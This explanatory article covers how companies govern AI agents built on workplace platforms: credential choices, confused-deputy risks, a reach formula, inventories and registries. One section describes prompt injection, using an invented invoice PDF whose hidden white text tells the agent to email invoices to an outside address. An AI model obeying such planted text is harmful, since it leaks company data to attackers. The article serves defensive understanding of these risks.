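# Workplace AI agents and company data: inventories, human approval and audit logs on agent-builder platforms

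## What an agent-builder platform is and how its agents connect to company systems

An agent-builder platform is a product that lets employees make AI agents for their own work, mostly without writing code. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through connected tools. For example, it can search a mailbox, open a spreadsheet, post a message or send an email. The main platforms in late 2026 are ChatGPT workspace agents, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise. Companies adopt these platforms so that staff can hand over recurring chores. Every agent is also a new way into the company's email, storage and messaging, and the employee who builds it may never have had to think about data access before.

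OpenAI's introductory guide *Workspace agents* (2026) breaks an agent down into a trigger that starts it, a process it follows, and the tools it can use. A conventional automated workflow also has triggers and tools, but it takes the same path every time until somebody changes its logic, whereas an agent uses a model to interpret what it finds and decide how to proceed. A reviewer can therefore see what a conventional workflow will do by reading its steps, but an agent's instructions show only what its maker wants it to do. Its connected tools show what it could do, which may be much more.

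### How an employee makes an agent

Later sections return to the following invented example. A company's suppliers send their invoices to a shared Gmail mailbox. An accounts clerk checks each invoice against a purchase order in a Google Drive folder, tells colleagues on Slack (a workplace messaging service) which ones don't match, and emails a list of payments to an outside auditor at the end of each month. The clerk decides to make an agent to do all this, and so becomes a "builder", the field's term for an employee who makes an agent.

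To build an agent on ChatGPT, the clerk types a description of the job, corrects the plan the software drafts, chooses tools, tries the agent on a sample request and presses "Create", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. None of this requires programming. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), a manager at the software company Rippling reports that a sales consultant there built an agent "end to end without an engineering team". The agent researches customers, summarises sales calls and posts briefs to Slack, work that used to take sales staff five to six hours a week. A testimonial in a vendor's announcement is weak evidence about the typical agent, but it does show that a sales consultant can build one.

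The finished invoice agent has these parts:

| Part | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Match each new invoice to its purchase order, report mismatches, send the auditor a list at month's end |
| Connectors | Gmail (the shared mailbox), Google Drive (the purchase orders), Slack |
| Files | A PDF of the company's payment policy |
| Triggers | Every weekday at 8 a.m.; any mention of the agent in the accounts channel on Slack |
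| Audience | The accounts department |
| Actions that change something | Posting to Slack, emailing the auditor |

Whether anyone is watching an agent depends on what triggers it. A person who starts an agent in a chat window will probably read the answer. An agent on a schedule runs in the cloud whether or not its user is at work. In Slack, the builder can have an agent respond to every message in a channel or only to those that mention it by name. Another program can also start an agent through an API (an interface that lets one program send commands to another), for example when a new ticket arrives in a support system.

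Someone building an agent in ChatGPT can attach up to 10 GB of files to it, at up to 512 MB each. Each attached file is a copy, so if the company later restricts the original in Drive, the agent keeps the old version and anyone who can use the agent can still ask about it.

The clerk separately chooses who can use the agent, and can keep it private, open it to anyone in the company who has the link, or list it in the company's directory. The clerk can also give named colleagues, or a whole group, the right to edit it. OpenAI lets these editors rewrite the instructions and publish new versions, so the agent that the accounts department runs in June may differ from the one the clerk tested in May.

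### How the agent gets into other systems

A connector links an agent to another system, such as Gmail or SharePoint. OpenAI now calls connectors "apps" and also bundles them with reusable instructions into "plugins". According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, installing a plugin and granting access to its apps are separate controls, so an employee with a plugin in their list does not automatically have access to those apps.

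The clerk connects the mailbox through a sign-in procedure called OAuth, which OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes. First, an administrator enables the Gmail connector for the company or for certain roles. The clerk then signs in on Google's own page, which lists the permissions ChatGPT is requesting. Each permission is called a scope. One scope might cover reading mail, and another sending it. If the clerk agrees, Google issues an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission, and the platform attaches it to each later request. ChatGPT never receives the password. Access tokens expire quickly, but the platform obtains new ones with a longer-lived credential that it keeps in encrypted storage, so the invoice agent can open the mailbox at 8 a.m. without anyone signing in.

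On the sign-in page for Google services, a user can connect fewer apps but must approve every permission requested for the ones selected, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting plugins and apps in ChatGPT*. If the clerk wants an agent that reads mail but never sends it, an administrator has to switch off sending for the connector, or the builder has to restrict the agent afterwards. Unless someone adds a narrower rule, the agent can also look through everything the connected account can open in Drive, not just the purchase order folder the clerk has in mind.

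It therefore matters whether the agent uses the account of the person running it, its builder's account, or a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. A service account for the invoice agent could have access to only one mailbox and one folder. OpenAI recommends service accounts wherever several people share an agent's connection.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the limits on an agent's access to data: the permissions in the source system, the scopes, the connectors and actions that administrators have enabled, and the choice of account. An action through a single connector must satisfy all of these limits. For example, an agent can send an email only if the administrator allows sending, the scope covers it and the account has the right to do it. An agent with several connectors can also combine their actions. If it can read contracts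 in Drive and send email through Gmail, it can mail a contract to a stranger, even if no one ever considered the two connectors together. The term "reach" means every action an agent can take on every object that its connected accounts can open.

A company can connect a system that has no ready-made connector through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 for attaching tools to language-model software. The company or a supplier runs an MCP server, a program that lists tools and carries out the agent's calls to them, and any platform that supports the standard can use it. If the clerk's company put its accounting software behind such a server, the invoice agent could look up payments as well as invoices. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Studio both accept MCP servers. OpenAI does not vet custom servers, which run outside its systems, and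 advises customers to treat any data sent to these servers as shared with an outside party.

### Write actions and prompt injection

A write action sends, edits, shares or deletes something outside the agent, while a read action changes nothing there. The invoice agent reads far more than it writes, but colleagues and outsiders notice its two write actions, and nobody can recall an email once the auditor has it. ChatGPT workspace agents ask a person for approval before each write action unless the builder changes that setting.

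Prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that an agent mistakes for instructions. It is possible because the language model receives the builder's instructions and the content the agent fetches as one body of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are instructions. For example, a PDF might arrive in the invoice mailbox with a line in white type on a white background, telling the reader to send the last quarter's invoices to a certain address for "verification". A clerk would not see the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of the text, and the agent might comply.

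The invoice agent is vulnerable to injected instructions because anyone can write to an invoice address and the agent can send mail. OpenAI keeps access tokens out of the text that the model receives, which makes it hard for an injected instruction to steal them. But the attacker in this example doesn't need the token, because the platform attaches it when the agent asks to send the email. In its launch announcement, OpenAI mentions built-in safeguards against such misleading content. In its whitepaper, it still tells administrators who connect custom MCP tools to monitor for injection, so it evidently does not consider the safeguards complete.

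### The main platforms

OpenAI released workspace agents as a research preview on 22 April 2026 and made them generally available to Business, Enterprise and Edu customers on 22 May, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. For Enterprise customers, they were off at launch until an administrator enabled them. OpenAI has since added other ways for ChatGPT to act on company data by itself. In August it introduced tasks that start when a Gmail or Slack message arrives, which administrators must switch on. In late September it added recurring tasks that a team owns jointly, and an @ChatGPT assistant that employees can address inside Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, its older builder. Most Enterprise customers lost the ability to make new ones on 26 October, and the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. A security team that approved ChatGPT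 in the spring now has several kinds of agent to consider, controlled by different settings.

Microsoft describes Copilot Studio as a low-code platform on which it runs the infrastructure and customers build agents through a graphical interface. Builders can also describe an agent in plain language, then publish it to several channels at once. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced Copilot Studio agents with their own accounts and memory, which belong to the organisation and remain when employees change jobs. An invoice agent of this type would keep working after the clerk left. This is convenient for the accounts department, but the agent can also keep its access after the person who understood it has left.

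Gemini Enterprise includes Workflow Builder (formerly Agent Designer), a no-code tool for employees. It makes conversational agents and step-by-step workflows, and a workflow can include a point where a person must sign off. Google's *Workflow Builder overview* emphasises that employees can build only with the connectors, tools and permissions that the administrator has provided, so agents do nothing that the company has not "explicitly authorized". This holds for each tool individually, but an administrator who provides Gmail and Drive has not necessarily reviewed an agent that copies from one into the other.

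Zapier and n8n began as automation tools in which a user links an event in one program to fixed steps in others (when a form arrives, add a row to a spreadsheet). Both later added steps in which a language model picks the action. Their appeal is their wide range of connectors, but the connections are set up in Zapier or n8n, which is awkward for a security team. A department can sign up for Zapier by itself or run n8n on its own server, and the resulting agents don't appear in OpenAI's or Google's administrative console.

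### Why approving the platform is not enough

Before a company adopts one of these products, its security and legal staff usually check how the vendor encrypts data, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on it. The answers apply to every agent on the platform. The review doesn't cover which mailbox a given agent reads, who can run it or whom it writes to, because a builder makes those choices later, perhaps months later, and can change them at any time. The invoice agent might begin as a private experiment that only reads, and by the following month it might post, send email and be open to a whole department, all under the same approval.

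Approving a platform gives a company some control over its agents. An administrator who disables a connector disables it for every future agent, and tight settings at the start limit what builders can make. But an agent without access to email or files is not much use for office work, so in practice companies leave the important connectors on, and the risk comes from what people build within those limits.

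Companies now have so many agents that it is hard to keep track of them informally. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for overseeing agents from Microsoft and other makers, since it launched in May 2026. Many of these agents may be idle or abandoned, but an abandoned agent can still have working connections. Microsoft lists several questions that this scale raises, starting with who owns each agent.

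Four controls apply to individual agents instead of the platform. The most basic is an inventory, which records the organisation's agents, who built and owns each one, and what it can reach. Without an inventory, nobody in security knows that the invoice agent exists. Creation rules determine who may build agents, which connectors builders may use and how widely they may publish their agents. The company could let the clerk build the agent but have someone else check it before the whole department can run it. An approval gate holds a proposed action, such as the email to the auditor, until a person allows or refuses it. The audit log is a time-stamped record of changes to agents and of what the agents did. If last quarter's invoices reach a stranger, investigators will need the log to find out which message triggered the agent, whose account it used and who last edited its instructions.

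## Whose permissions an agent uses

A connector works through an account in the system it connects to, and the agent can open only what that account can open. In ChatGPT, the builder chooses between two settings for each connection. Under "end-user account", each person who runs the agent signs in with their own login. Under "agent-owned account", everyone who runs the agent shares one connection, and nobody signs in during the run. The shared connection may use a service account or the builder's personal login, and the two have very different consequences.

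Invented figures for the invoice agent show the difference. The purchase order folder in Google Drive holds 1,200 files. The clerk who built the agent can open 14,000 files in Drive, a junior colleague 2,500 and the finance director 60,000. All three people can open every file in the folder, and the clerk can open everything the junior colleague can. The table shows how many Drive files the agent can open in each case.

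| Connected account | The clerk runs the agent | The junior runs it | The director runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user's | 14,000 | 2,500 | 60,000 |
| Builder's (the clerk's) | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Service account with access to the folder only | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The choice of account doesn't protect anything the builder puts inside the agent. In ChatGPT, anyone with permission to chat with an agent can also view its instructions and list of tools. If the clerk typed a supplier's bank details into the instructions, the whole accounts department could read them under any of the three arrangements.

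### The end user's account

Under this arrangement, when the junior runs the agent, the agent can fetch only what the junior could open by hand. It also acts under the junior's name, so the auditor receives an email from the junior's address. If the junior isn't allowed to send from the shared mailbox, the agent can't either.

One drawback is that the same agent gives different people different answers. If a purchase order sits in a subfolder that the clerk can open but the junior can't, the agent may report to the junior that the invoice has no purchase order, when it would have found a match for the clerk. The two of them might not realise why their answers differ.

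The director's column is more worrying because an agent that needs 1,200 files can open 60,000 when the director runs it. Hidden instructions in an invoice could then direct the agent to use any of them. Running an agent under the end user's account stops staff from gaining extra access through it, but does little to protect the person running it from what the agent reads.

It also works best when somebody is there to sign in, as with an agent that people open in a chat window. It is poorly suited to scheduled or Slack-based agents.

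### The builder's account

If the clerk connects Drive with a personal login and shares the agent, the junior gains access to 11,500 files. Suppose the junior asks the agent what the payroll spreadsheet lists for a certain manager. The agent sends Drive a request with the clerk's access token. Drive confirms that the clerk may open the spreadsheet and returns it, and the agent passes the answer to the junior. Every permission check worked correctly, but none covered the junior's permissions, because the request to Drive didn't identify the junior.

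Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A program with broad permissions (the deputy) uses them to carry out a request from someone with narrower ones. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, following a case involving a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where a company kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records. Agents are more exposed to this problem than compilers because people can ask them for almost anything in ordinary language.

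Even an innocent, vague question from the junior can lead the agent to search everything the clerk can open and quote from whatever matches. The clerk could instruct the agent to discuss only invoices, but a language model may fail to follow an instruction, whereas Drive always enforces its permissions.

The problem applies to actions as well as data. OpenAI warns administrators that when creators publish agents with their own credentials, other users may be able to act through those connections "as the creator". If the junior has the agent email the auditor, the email would come from the clerk. The extra access also changes with the clerk's job. If the clerk moves to payroll and gains access to a new folder, everyone who can run the agent gains access too.

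Builders still have understandable reasons to run an agent on their own credentials. In January 2026, one builder described on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum an agent meant to give colleagues information from ServiceNow, a system for IT requests. The builder had read-only access, considered that sufficient, and wanted the agent to use it for everyone. A coworker had already found the setting that finally worked, which made the agent use the builder's credentials. Read-only access prevents damage to the records, but colleagues can still read every record that the builder can.

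### A service account

If the agent uses a service account that can open only the purchase order folder, it can reach the same 1,200 files no matter who runs it. The clerk can reach far less through the agent than by hand, but the job needs only those files. Because the account isn't tied to an employee, the agent can run at 8 a.m. regardless of anyone's working hours, and its access doesn't grow when somebody is promoted.

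An agent that uses a service account is still a confused deputy, though it can expose less data. If a temporary worker who has no access to the folder runs the agent, that worker gains access to 1,200 files. The agent is therefore safe to share only with people who are entitled to see everything its account can open. If the clerk lists it in the company's directory, everyone in the company can use it.

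A service account doesn't automatically have narrow access either. Somebody has to create it in Google's system and share only the one folder with it. An administrator in a hurry might give it the entire Drive, which would be worse than using the clerk's login. Its access can also widen gradually if several agents use the same account and each new agent needs another folder. An accounts clerk usually can't create a service account without help from the IT department, but can use their own login immediately. Connecting the personal login, against OpenAI's advice, is therefore the quickest way to finish building the agent.

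### Calculating reach

The account is one of several things that determine an agent's reach, and a short formula shows how they fit together. For one connector, let $A$ be the set of actions that the administrator allows, $B$ the set that the builder allows, $S$ the set that the scope covers, and $O$ the set of objects that the connected account can open. The agent's reach through that connector is

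$$R = (A \cap B \cap S) \times O$$

Through each connector, the agent can reach every pairing of an action that appears in all three sets with an object the account can open. Its total reach is all of these pairs across all of its connectors. This is an upper limit, because the other system can still block a particular pair. For example, an account may have the right to open a file but not to edit it.

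Suppose the administrator allows reading and editing in Drive, the scope covers reading, editing and sharing, and the clerk restricts the agent to reading. Reading is the only action all three allow. The agent's reach through Drive, counted in pairs of one action and one file, is then 14,000 with the clerk's account and 1,200 with the narrow service account. If the clerk had left editing on, these figures would be up to 28,000 and 2,400. In this invented case, removing editing cuts the agent's reach by at most half, while switching to the service account cuts it by more than nine tenths.

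When an agent runs under the end user's account, $O$ depends on who is running it, so its reach has no single figure. A cautious reviewer would use the largest value for anyone in the agent's audience, here the director's 60,000.

The formula is useful for finding access that the job doesn't need and the setting that would remove it. But a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more risk, because changing the bank details on one supplier's record could cost the company more than reading a thousand old purchase orders.

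Reach also doesn't yet account for how connectors work together. If an agent can read from $r$ sources and write to $w$ destinations, data can leave by up to $r \times w$ routes. The invoice agent reads from three sources (the mailbox, Drive and Slack) and writes to two destinations (Slack and email), so approving its three connectors opens six routes.

The number of routes grows faster than the number of connectors. If the clerk added the personnel system as a fourth source, the invoice agent would have eight routes. An agent with ten sources and five destinations would have up to fifty. Removing a destination eliminates several routes at once. Without email, the invoice agent would have three routes, all ending in Slack.

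Some routes will be closed in practice, for example by a fixed rule on which email domains the agent may write to. In other ways, $r \times w$ is too low. Email counts as one destination, but without such a rule the agent can write to any address. A custom MCP server can also be a destination even when the agent only uses it to look things up, because whoever runs the server receives the search terms. If an injected instruction made the agent "look up" the contents of a contract there, the contract would leave the company without any write action.

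### Why agents in Slack need a shared connection

The clerk wants colleagues to be able to mention the invoice agent in the accounts channel on Slack, so the agent can't rely on end users' own accounts. According to OpenAI's security overview, Slack can't pause a run while each person who calls the agent signs in, so an agent there generally has to use a connection that somebody set up beforehand. This applies to all of the agent's app connections. If the clerk built the agent with end-user accounts and later wants to add Slack, the clerk must first switch Gmail and Drive to shared connections.

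If the clerk uses a personal login, that switch increases the number of files the junior can reach from 2,500 to 14,000. It can look like a technical detail of the Slack setup, and it may happen long after someone in security reviewed and approved the agent.

OpenAI tells builders always to use a service account for the shared connection, because a personal one can "inadvertently allow access" to the builder's data for anyone who invokes the agent. If builders use a personal account anyway, OpenAI advises them to keep the agent in a trusted channel with only company employees and to limit the actions the connection can perform. It recommends that administrators let only people who understand the risk publish agents with their own connections, keep sensitive apps out of those agents, and regularly audit the agents' configurations.

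The advice about the channel matters because channel membership largely decides who can use the clerk's access. OpenAI says its role-based limits on running agents apply in ChatGPT. In Slack, a project manager who adds an outside contractor to the accounts channel to discuss one late payment may also give that contractor a way into the clerk's files, even if neither the project manager nor the clerk uses or changes the agent.

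The agent's memory is divided the same way. In ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps an agent's memory separate for each user. In Slack, the agent has one memory for the whole channel, so details it retains from the director's question could appear in a later answer to the junior.

OpenAI's advice is sound, but it is not enforced. A builder with the necessary role can connect a personal account and continue despite the warning. An administrator who wants to rule this out has to withhold the permission to publish agents with agent-owned connections. That permission also covers service accounts, so withholding it would stop the clerk from publishing the better version of the agent, which uses a service account.

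### Microsoft's control on builders' credentials

Copilot Studio offers a similar choice between the end user's credentials and the builder's, which Microsoft calls "maker-provided credentials". New connectors use the end user's credentials by default. If the builder changes this, Microsoft says, a security scan shows a warning before the agent goes live.

Administrators can take the choice away by allowing only end-user credentials in an environment or a group of environments. An environment is a container in Microsoft's Power Platform that holds a set of agents and their settings. According to Microsoft's documentation, once administrators do this, every tool in every agent there, old or new, immediately requires the end user's sign-in. This includes tools that run a fixed workflow in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation product. The control also stops agents from using other stored credentials,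 such as API keys (long-lived codes that let a program into another system). For agents that people run in a chat, this removes the confused deputy problem, because the junior signs in with their own account and gets 2,500 files.

The restriction is off by default, so builders may use either kind of credential until an administrator turns it on. Microsoft warns that agents with scheduled or autonomous triggers will then fail, because each tool call needs a live user. For example, an invoice agent scheduled to start at 8 a.m. every day would stop working the next morning.

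A company could avoid this by putting chat agents in a restricted environment and scheduled agents in an unrestricted one. Microsoft suggests using the restriction in sensitive or production environments where builders share agents with other people. But the agents that keep stored credentials would then be the scheduled ones, which nobody watches while they run.

Microsoft delayed the control's general release by almost a year. In a notice reproduced by itelio, it promised a preview in early August 2025 and general release that autumn. The notices in cloudscout.one's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2025) first set the release for 19 September, then moved it to 30 October in a message from October. Microsoft's release plan for 2026 lists the preview as 3 September 2025 and general release as August 2026. A further notice on itelio narrowed the general release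 date to 25 August.

It is unclear whether Microsoft met this last date. The Microsoft 365 Roadmap entry of the same name (2026), published in July, lists the control as in development. The documentation gives full instructions for using it but no release date. An administrator can check whether a particular company has the control by looking for "Control maker credential options" among an environment's features in the Power Platform admin center.

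Microsoft has also planned a more selective control, described in the Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026). It would stop builders from sharing agents that rely on their own credentials, while still letting people build and experiment. The clerk could presumably keep a private agent on a personal login but not share it with the department. This fits the problem better, since a private agent that uses the clerk's own login gives the clerk no additional access. A notice from itelio gives 24 July 2026 as the preview date, and Microsoft's release plan listed general release for September.

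### Separate identities for agents

An agent that works through an employee's login looks like that employee to every system it uses. Microsoft Entra Agent ID instead gives each agent its own entry in Entra, the directory that holds a company's Microsoft accounts. Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. Companies can also use it for agents from other platforms, including n8n.

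Copilot Studio now creates an Agent ID for every new agent, and administrators can no longer opt out, as KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported in November. Microsoft's pages give different start dates for this change. KBY Technologies found May and July 2026, and Microsoft's *Migrate Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID* gives 18 March. Agents created before the change may still use an older type of registration, so a company can't assume that all its agents have an Agent ID.

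The main benefit is that permissions and sign-ins can belong to an identifiable agent. Every access token that Entra issues names one subject, the identity that receives it. According to Microsoft, the subject depends on how the agent is working:

- When an agent acts for a user, the token represents the user and also identifies the agent.
- When an agent acts alone, the agent is the subject.
- When an agent has a full user account of its own, that account is the subject.

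The first pattern makes it possible to tell whether the junior opened a file or an agent opened it for them. Copilot Studio also records the agent's owner as its sponsor, so someone is accountable for the agent.

An agent's ID doesn't determine whose permissions it uses. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that outside Microsoft Teams, agents still call connectors through Power Platform's existing sign-in method, so an agent can have its own name in the directory and still open SharePoint with an employee's credentials.

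The same document describes the permissions that administrators see in Entra for each agent. If the builder adds an entire connector, the entry shows that the agent may perform any of the connector's operations. If the builder adds individual actions, the entry lists only those. In terms of the reach formula, the entry shows the actions well but almost nothing about $O$. An administrator can see that the invoice agent may read files, but not whether it can read 1,200 or 14,000 of them. Custom connectors and MCP servers, which the platform's vendor knows least about, add no permissions to the entry.

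Conditional Access is the part of Entra that applies conditions to a sign-in, such as requiring a certain network location. According to Microsoft's document, it affects these agent identities only when the agents run in Teams. On other channels, an administrator can still read the agent's permissions, but a Conditional Access rule for the agent won't stop a connector call.

Microsoft requires an Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licence for Agent ID's features, and some of the security functions need a further licence. KBY Technologies points out that a company without these licences can see its agents' identities but can't apply access policies to them. It also notes that a policy written for users doesn't cover agents that have user accounts, so an administrator who assumes "all users" includes them would leave them uncovered.

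Developers who make agents outside Copilot Studio face another risk. Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials, while each identity holds its own permissions. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may get access to every agent made from it. Copilot Studio's agents are better protected from this because Microsoft owns their blueprint and nobody in the customer's company can issue tokens with it. For other blueprints, the number of people who can create them matters, and Redmond's *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (2026) reports that a forthcoming setting will let ordinary users create them by default.

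Agents with their own accounts, which Moore announced in October, extend the service account approach. According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, such an agent can have a directory profile, appear in the organisation chart, and take part in Teams and Outlook. This would solve two of the clerk's problems, because the agent could run at 8 a.m. without borrowing anyone's login, and the auditor would see that an agent had sent the email. But if colleagues can share documents with the agent as they do with each other, its access could grow every week without any change to the agent. Microsoft recommends a strict list of permitted connectors and actions, which would limit what the agent can do even if its permissions expand, but someone would still need to review the objects it can open.

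Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, tries to keep track of both the user and the agent. In *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform*, Krishnaprasad describes a design that passes the user's identity with the request to every system the agent calls, while autonomous agents use an identity of their own. The platform can then apply an access policy to both the user and the agent. The payroll system would receive the junior's identity and could refuse the request. This is the most direct remedy for the confused deputy, but every system along the way has to receive the user's identity and check it. Krishnaprasad is describing the company's own product and reports no test of how often the design works with outside systems. A scheduled agent also has no user whose identity could be passed with the request.

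No form of identity controls how data moves between connectors. If the invoice agent copied a file from Drive into an email, each system would correctly identify the agent and confirm its permission to act.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance that would apply across vendors. On 5 February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper in draft form. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards and practices to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, it covers the questions of how organisations should identify, authenticate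 and control agents that can enter company systems and act with little supervision. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

NIST has since begun a series of posts based partly on those responses. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), appeared in August and discusses current practices that create security problems for agents. It describes many of them as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades", and advises companies to build on the identity standards they already have. The builder's-account arrangement fits that description well, because staff shared passwords and left broad credentials in scripts long before language models existed. The usual remedies were individual accounts with narrow permissions. Agents differ in that the person using the borrowed access can now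 ask for anything in plain language, and requests can also come from text the agent reads, such as an invoice.

A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. The NCCoE has also released a summary of the comments it received and is still asking for more. In *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it sets no closing date and promises to publish resources and review feedback on a rolling basis. A company choosing an account for its invoice agent this winter has established identity practice and its vendors' warnings to go by, but no finished guidance from this project.

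## How an organisation finds and records its agents

A security team rarely has the facts it needs to work out the reach of every agent in the company. The clerk had no particular reason to report the agent, and other employees may build theirs on platforms the company has never approved. The team therefore has to find the agents before it can record them.

### What an inventory entry holds

An entry for the invoice agent might look like this in December. As before, the details are invented.

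| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Builder | The accounts clerk, May 2026 |
| Present owner | The accounts clerk; no second owner |
| Audience | The accounts department in ChatGPT (12 people); everyone in the accounts channel on Slack (15 people, one of them an outside contractor) |
| Connectors | Gmail, Google Drive, Slack |
| Connected accounts | The clerk's own logins (14,000 files in Drive) |
| Write actions | Posting to Slack; sending email to any address |
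| Triggers | 8 a.m. on weekdays; any mention in the accounts channel |
| Last use | This morning |
| Review status | Reviewed in May as a private, read-only agent; Slack and email added in June |

A reviewer can see from this entry that the agent runs on the clerk's login, that it can email anyone but only needs to email the auditor, and that nobody has reviewed it since it was first able to send email. The agent's name and description in the company directory would not show any of this.

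The builder and the current owner have separate fields because the clerk may hand the agent over or leave. A platform can usually fill in the connectors, triggers and last use automatically, but people have to supply the review status and confirm that the listed owner still accepts the job. The number of files is the hardest item to get because it depends on Google Drive permissions, which the agent-builder platform doesn't hold.

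An entry also goes out of date as soon as the clerk edits the agent. According to *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026), Microsoft's own IT department requires, at minimum, that administrators can see who created or modified everything employees create, and when, where and how it changed. The data must be comprehensive, current and readily accessible, because investigators and auditors rely on it too. A spreadsheet updated once a year would not meet this standard.

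### Where to look for agents

A security team can look for agents in the lists that platforms keep, in records of the access that employees have granted to outside apps, in network traffic and on employees' computers. No single source covers every agent. Suppose the company has two agents besides the clerk's. The marketing department has one in Zapier, on a subscription it bought itself, and an analyst has written a script that runs on a laptop, reads local files and calls a language model.

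| Agent | Platform's own list | App-access records | Network traffic | Scan of computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent in ChatGPT | Found | Shows ChatGPT but not the agent | Shows ChatGPT but not the agent | Missed |
| Marketing's agent in Zapier | Missed, unless IT can get into marketing's account | Shows Zapier but not the agent | Shows Zapier but not the agent | Missed |
| Analyst's script | Missed | Missed | May show a call to the model's provider | Sometimes found |

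The platform's own list is the most detailed source, since the platform needs an agent's configuration to run it, but it covers only the agents on that platform. Okta, which sells identity-management software, argues that a company whose teams build on four platforms ends up with four separate governance tools. Its product imports agents from several builders, including Microsoft's, Google's and Workday's, into one registry. The registry covers only platforms that someone has connected, and it is only as current as the last import.

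App-access records come from the OAuth sign-in. Google records which scopes the clerk granted to ChatGPT, and an administrator can list all such grants. The administrator can use the list to find platforms that nobody approved, like marketing's Zapier subscription, but it is a poor guide to the number of agents, because the clerk could build ten on the same grant. The records become more useful if employees can't grant access themselves. According to Powers and colleagues, Microsoft's IT department has switched off that ability for its own staff and checks that apps requesting Microsoft 365 data seek no more than they need.

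Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why network monitoring finds fewer agents than expected. The usual tools compare traffic logs with a catalogue of known apps. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 entries, but its tool can't discover an app that isn't listed. The logs show a connection to a model provider but not which program opened it, so an approved application and the analyst's script look the same. Laptops also spend much of their time outside the company's network. The invoice agent runs on OpenAI's servers and calls Google from there, so its work at 8 a.m. never crosses the company's network.

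### Microsoft's Agent 365 registry

Agent 365 is Microsoft's attempt to put agents from many sources into one registry. Microsoft's own agents and those that employees build in Copilot Studio are added automatically, according to Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry*. An entry shows the agent's capabilities, data sources, custom actions and permissions, any high-severity security alerts, and whether the agent no longer has an owner. From the same screen, an administrator can block an agent, delete it or give it a new owner.

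Microsoft says the registry can show draft agents only from Copilot Studio, not from its other builders, such as Agent Builder, Foundry and SharePoint. It also warns that totals may differ slightly between the registry and the usage reports, because the systems behind them update at different times.

Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026) describes much larger differences. The Microsoft 365 admin center counts agents that builders have published to channels, while the Power Platform admin center counts those built on Power Platform, including drafts. The Teams admin center covers agents native to Teams, and SharePoint agents are files stored across document libraries. Orchestry sells a competing inventory, so it has an interest in making Microsoft's look fragmented, but its explanation is plausible because each count covers a different set of agents.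 A manager who wants to know how many agents the company has should therefore check which ones the total includes.

A preview feature called registry sync adds agents on other companies' clouds to the registry. Microsoft lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie as supported platforms. An administrator has to connect each one, supply credentials and start synchronisation manually, because scheduled synchronisation is not yet available. ChatGPT is not on the list, so a company that relied on registry sync would not find the invoice agent.

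Registry sync also creates a new security risk. The Bedrock credentials must include permission to run and delete agents as well as list them, and the Databricks connection needs administrator access to the workspace. The delete permission is needed because deletion is the first action Microsoft offers on synchronised agents. But anyone who stole these credentials could do more than list agents, so the inventory should also include its own connections.

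In May 2026, Microsoft moved the registry from Entra to Agent 365. Entra still manages agents' identities, but its admin center lists only the agents that have an Entra Agent ID. According to Microsoft, the comprehensive list is now in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Anyone with the "AI Reader" role can view it without a specific licence. But the registry's figures on active users and running time start only once the company activates Agent 365 licences, which cost $15 per user per month.

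The move affected some agents as well as the screens that administrators use. Developers had registered these agents through an older programming interface, which Microsoft stopped supporting on 15 June. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through that interface would stop working unless somebody registered them again. A company would have needed a decent record of its agents to know which ones this affected.

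If an administrator finds an agent that looks wrong, Microsoft suggests quarantining it while someone reviews it, limiting its availability, and assessing who depends on it before reassigning or deleting it. Deleting the invoice agent immediately would leave the accounts department with unmatched invoices and perhaps no idea why.

Microsoft also uses the registry internally. In November 2025, its IT department counted more than 100,000 agents in the company's systems. By April 2026, Powers and colleagues put the number of enabled apps and agents together at over 500,000. The second figure includes apps, so the two don't give a growth rate. Either number is too large to review by hand, so administrators sort agents by permissions, connectors and usage, and apply rules and bulk actions, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* describes.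 When an agent called Cowork became the company's most widely used within weeks, they could analyse the activity of its 58,000 users in minutes.

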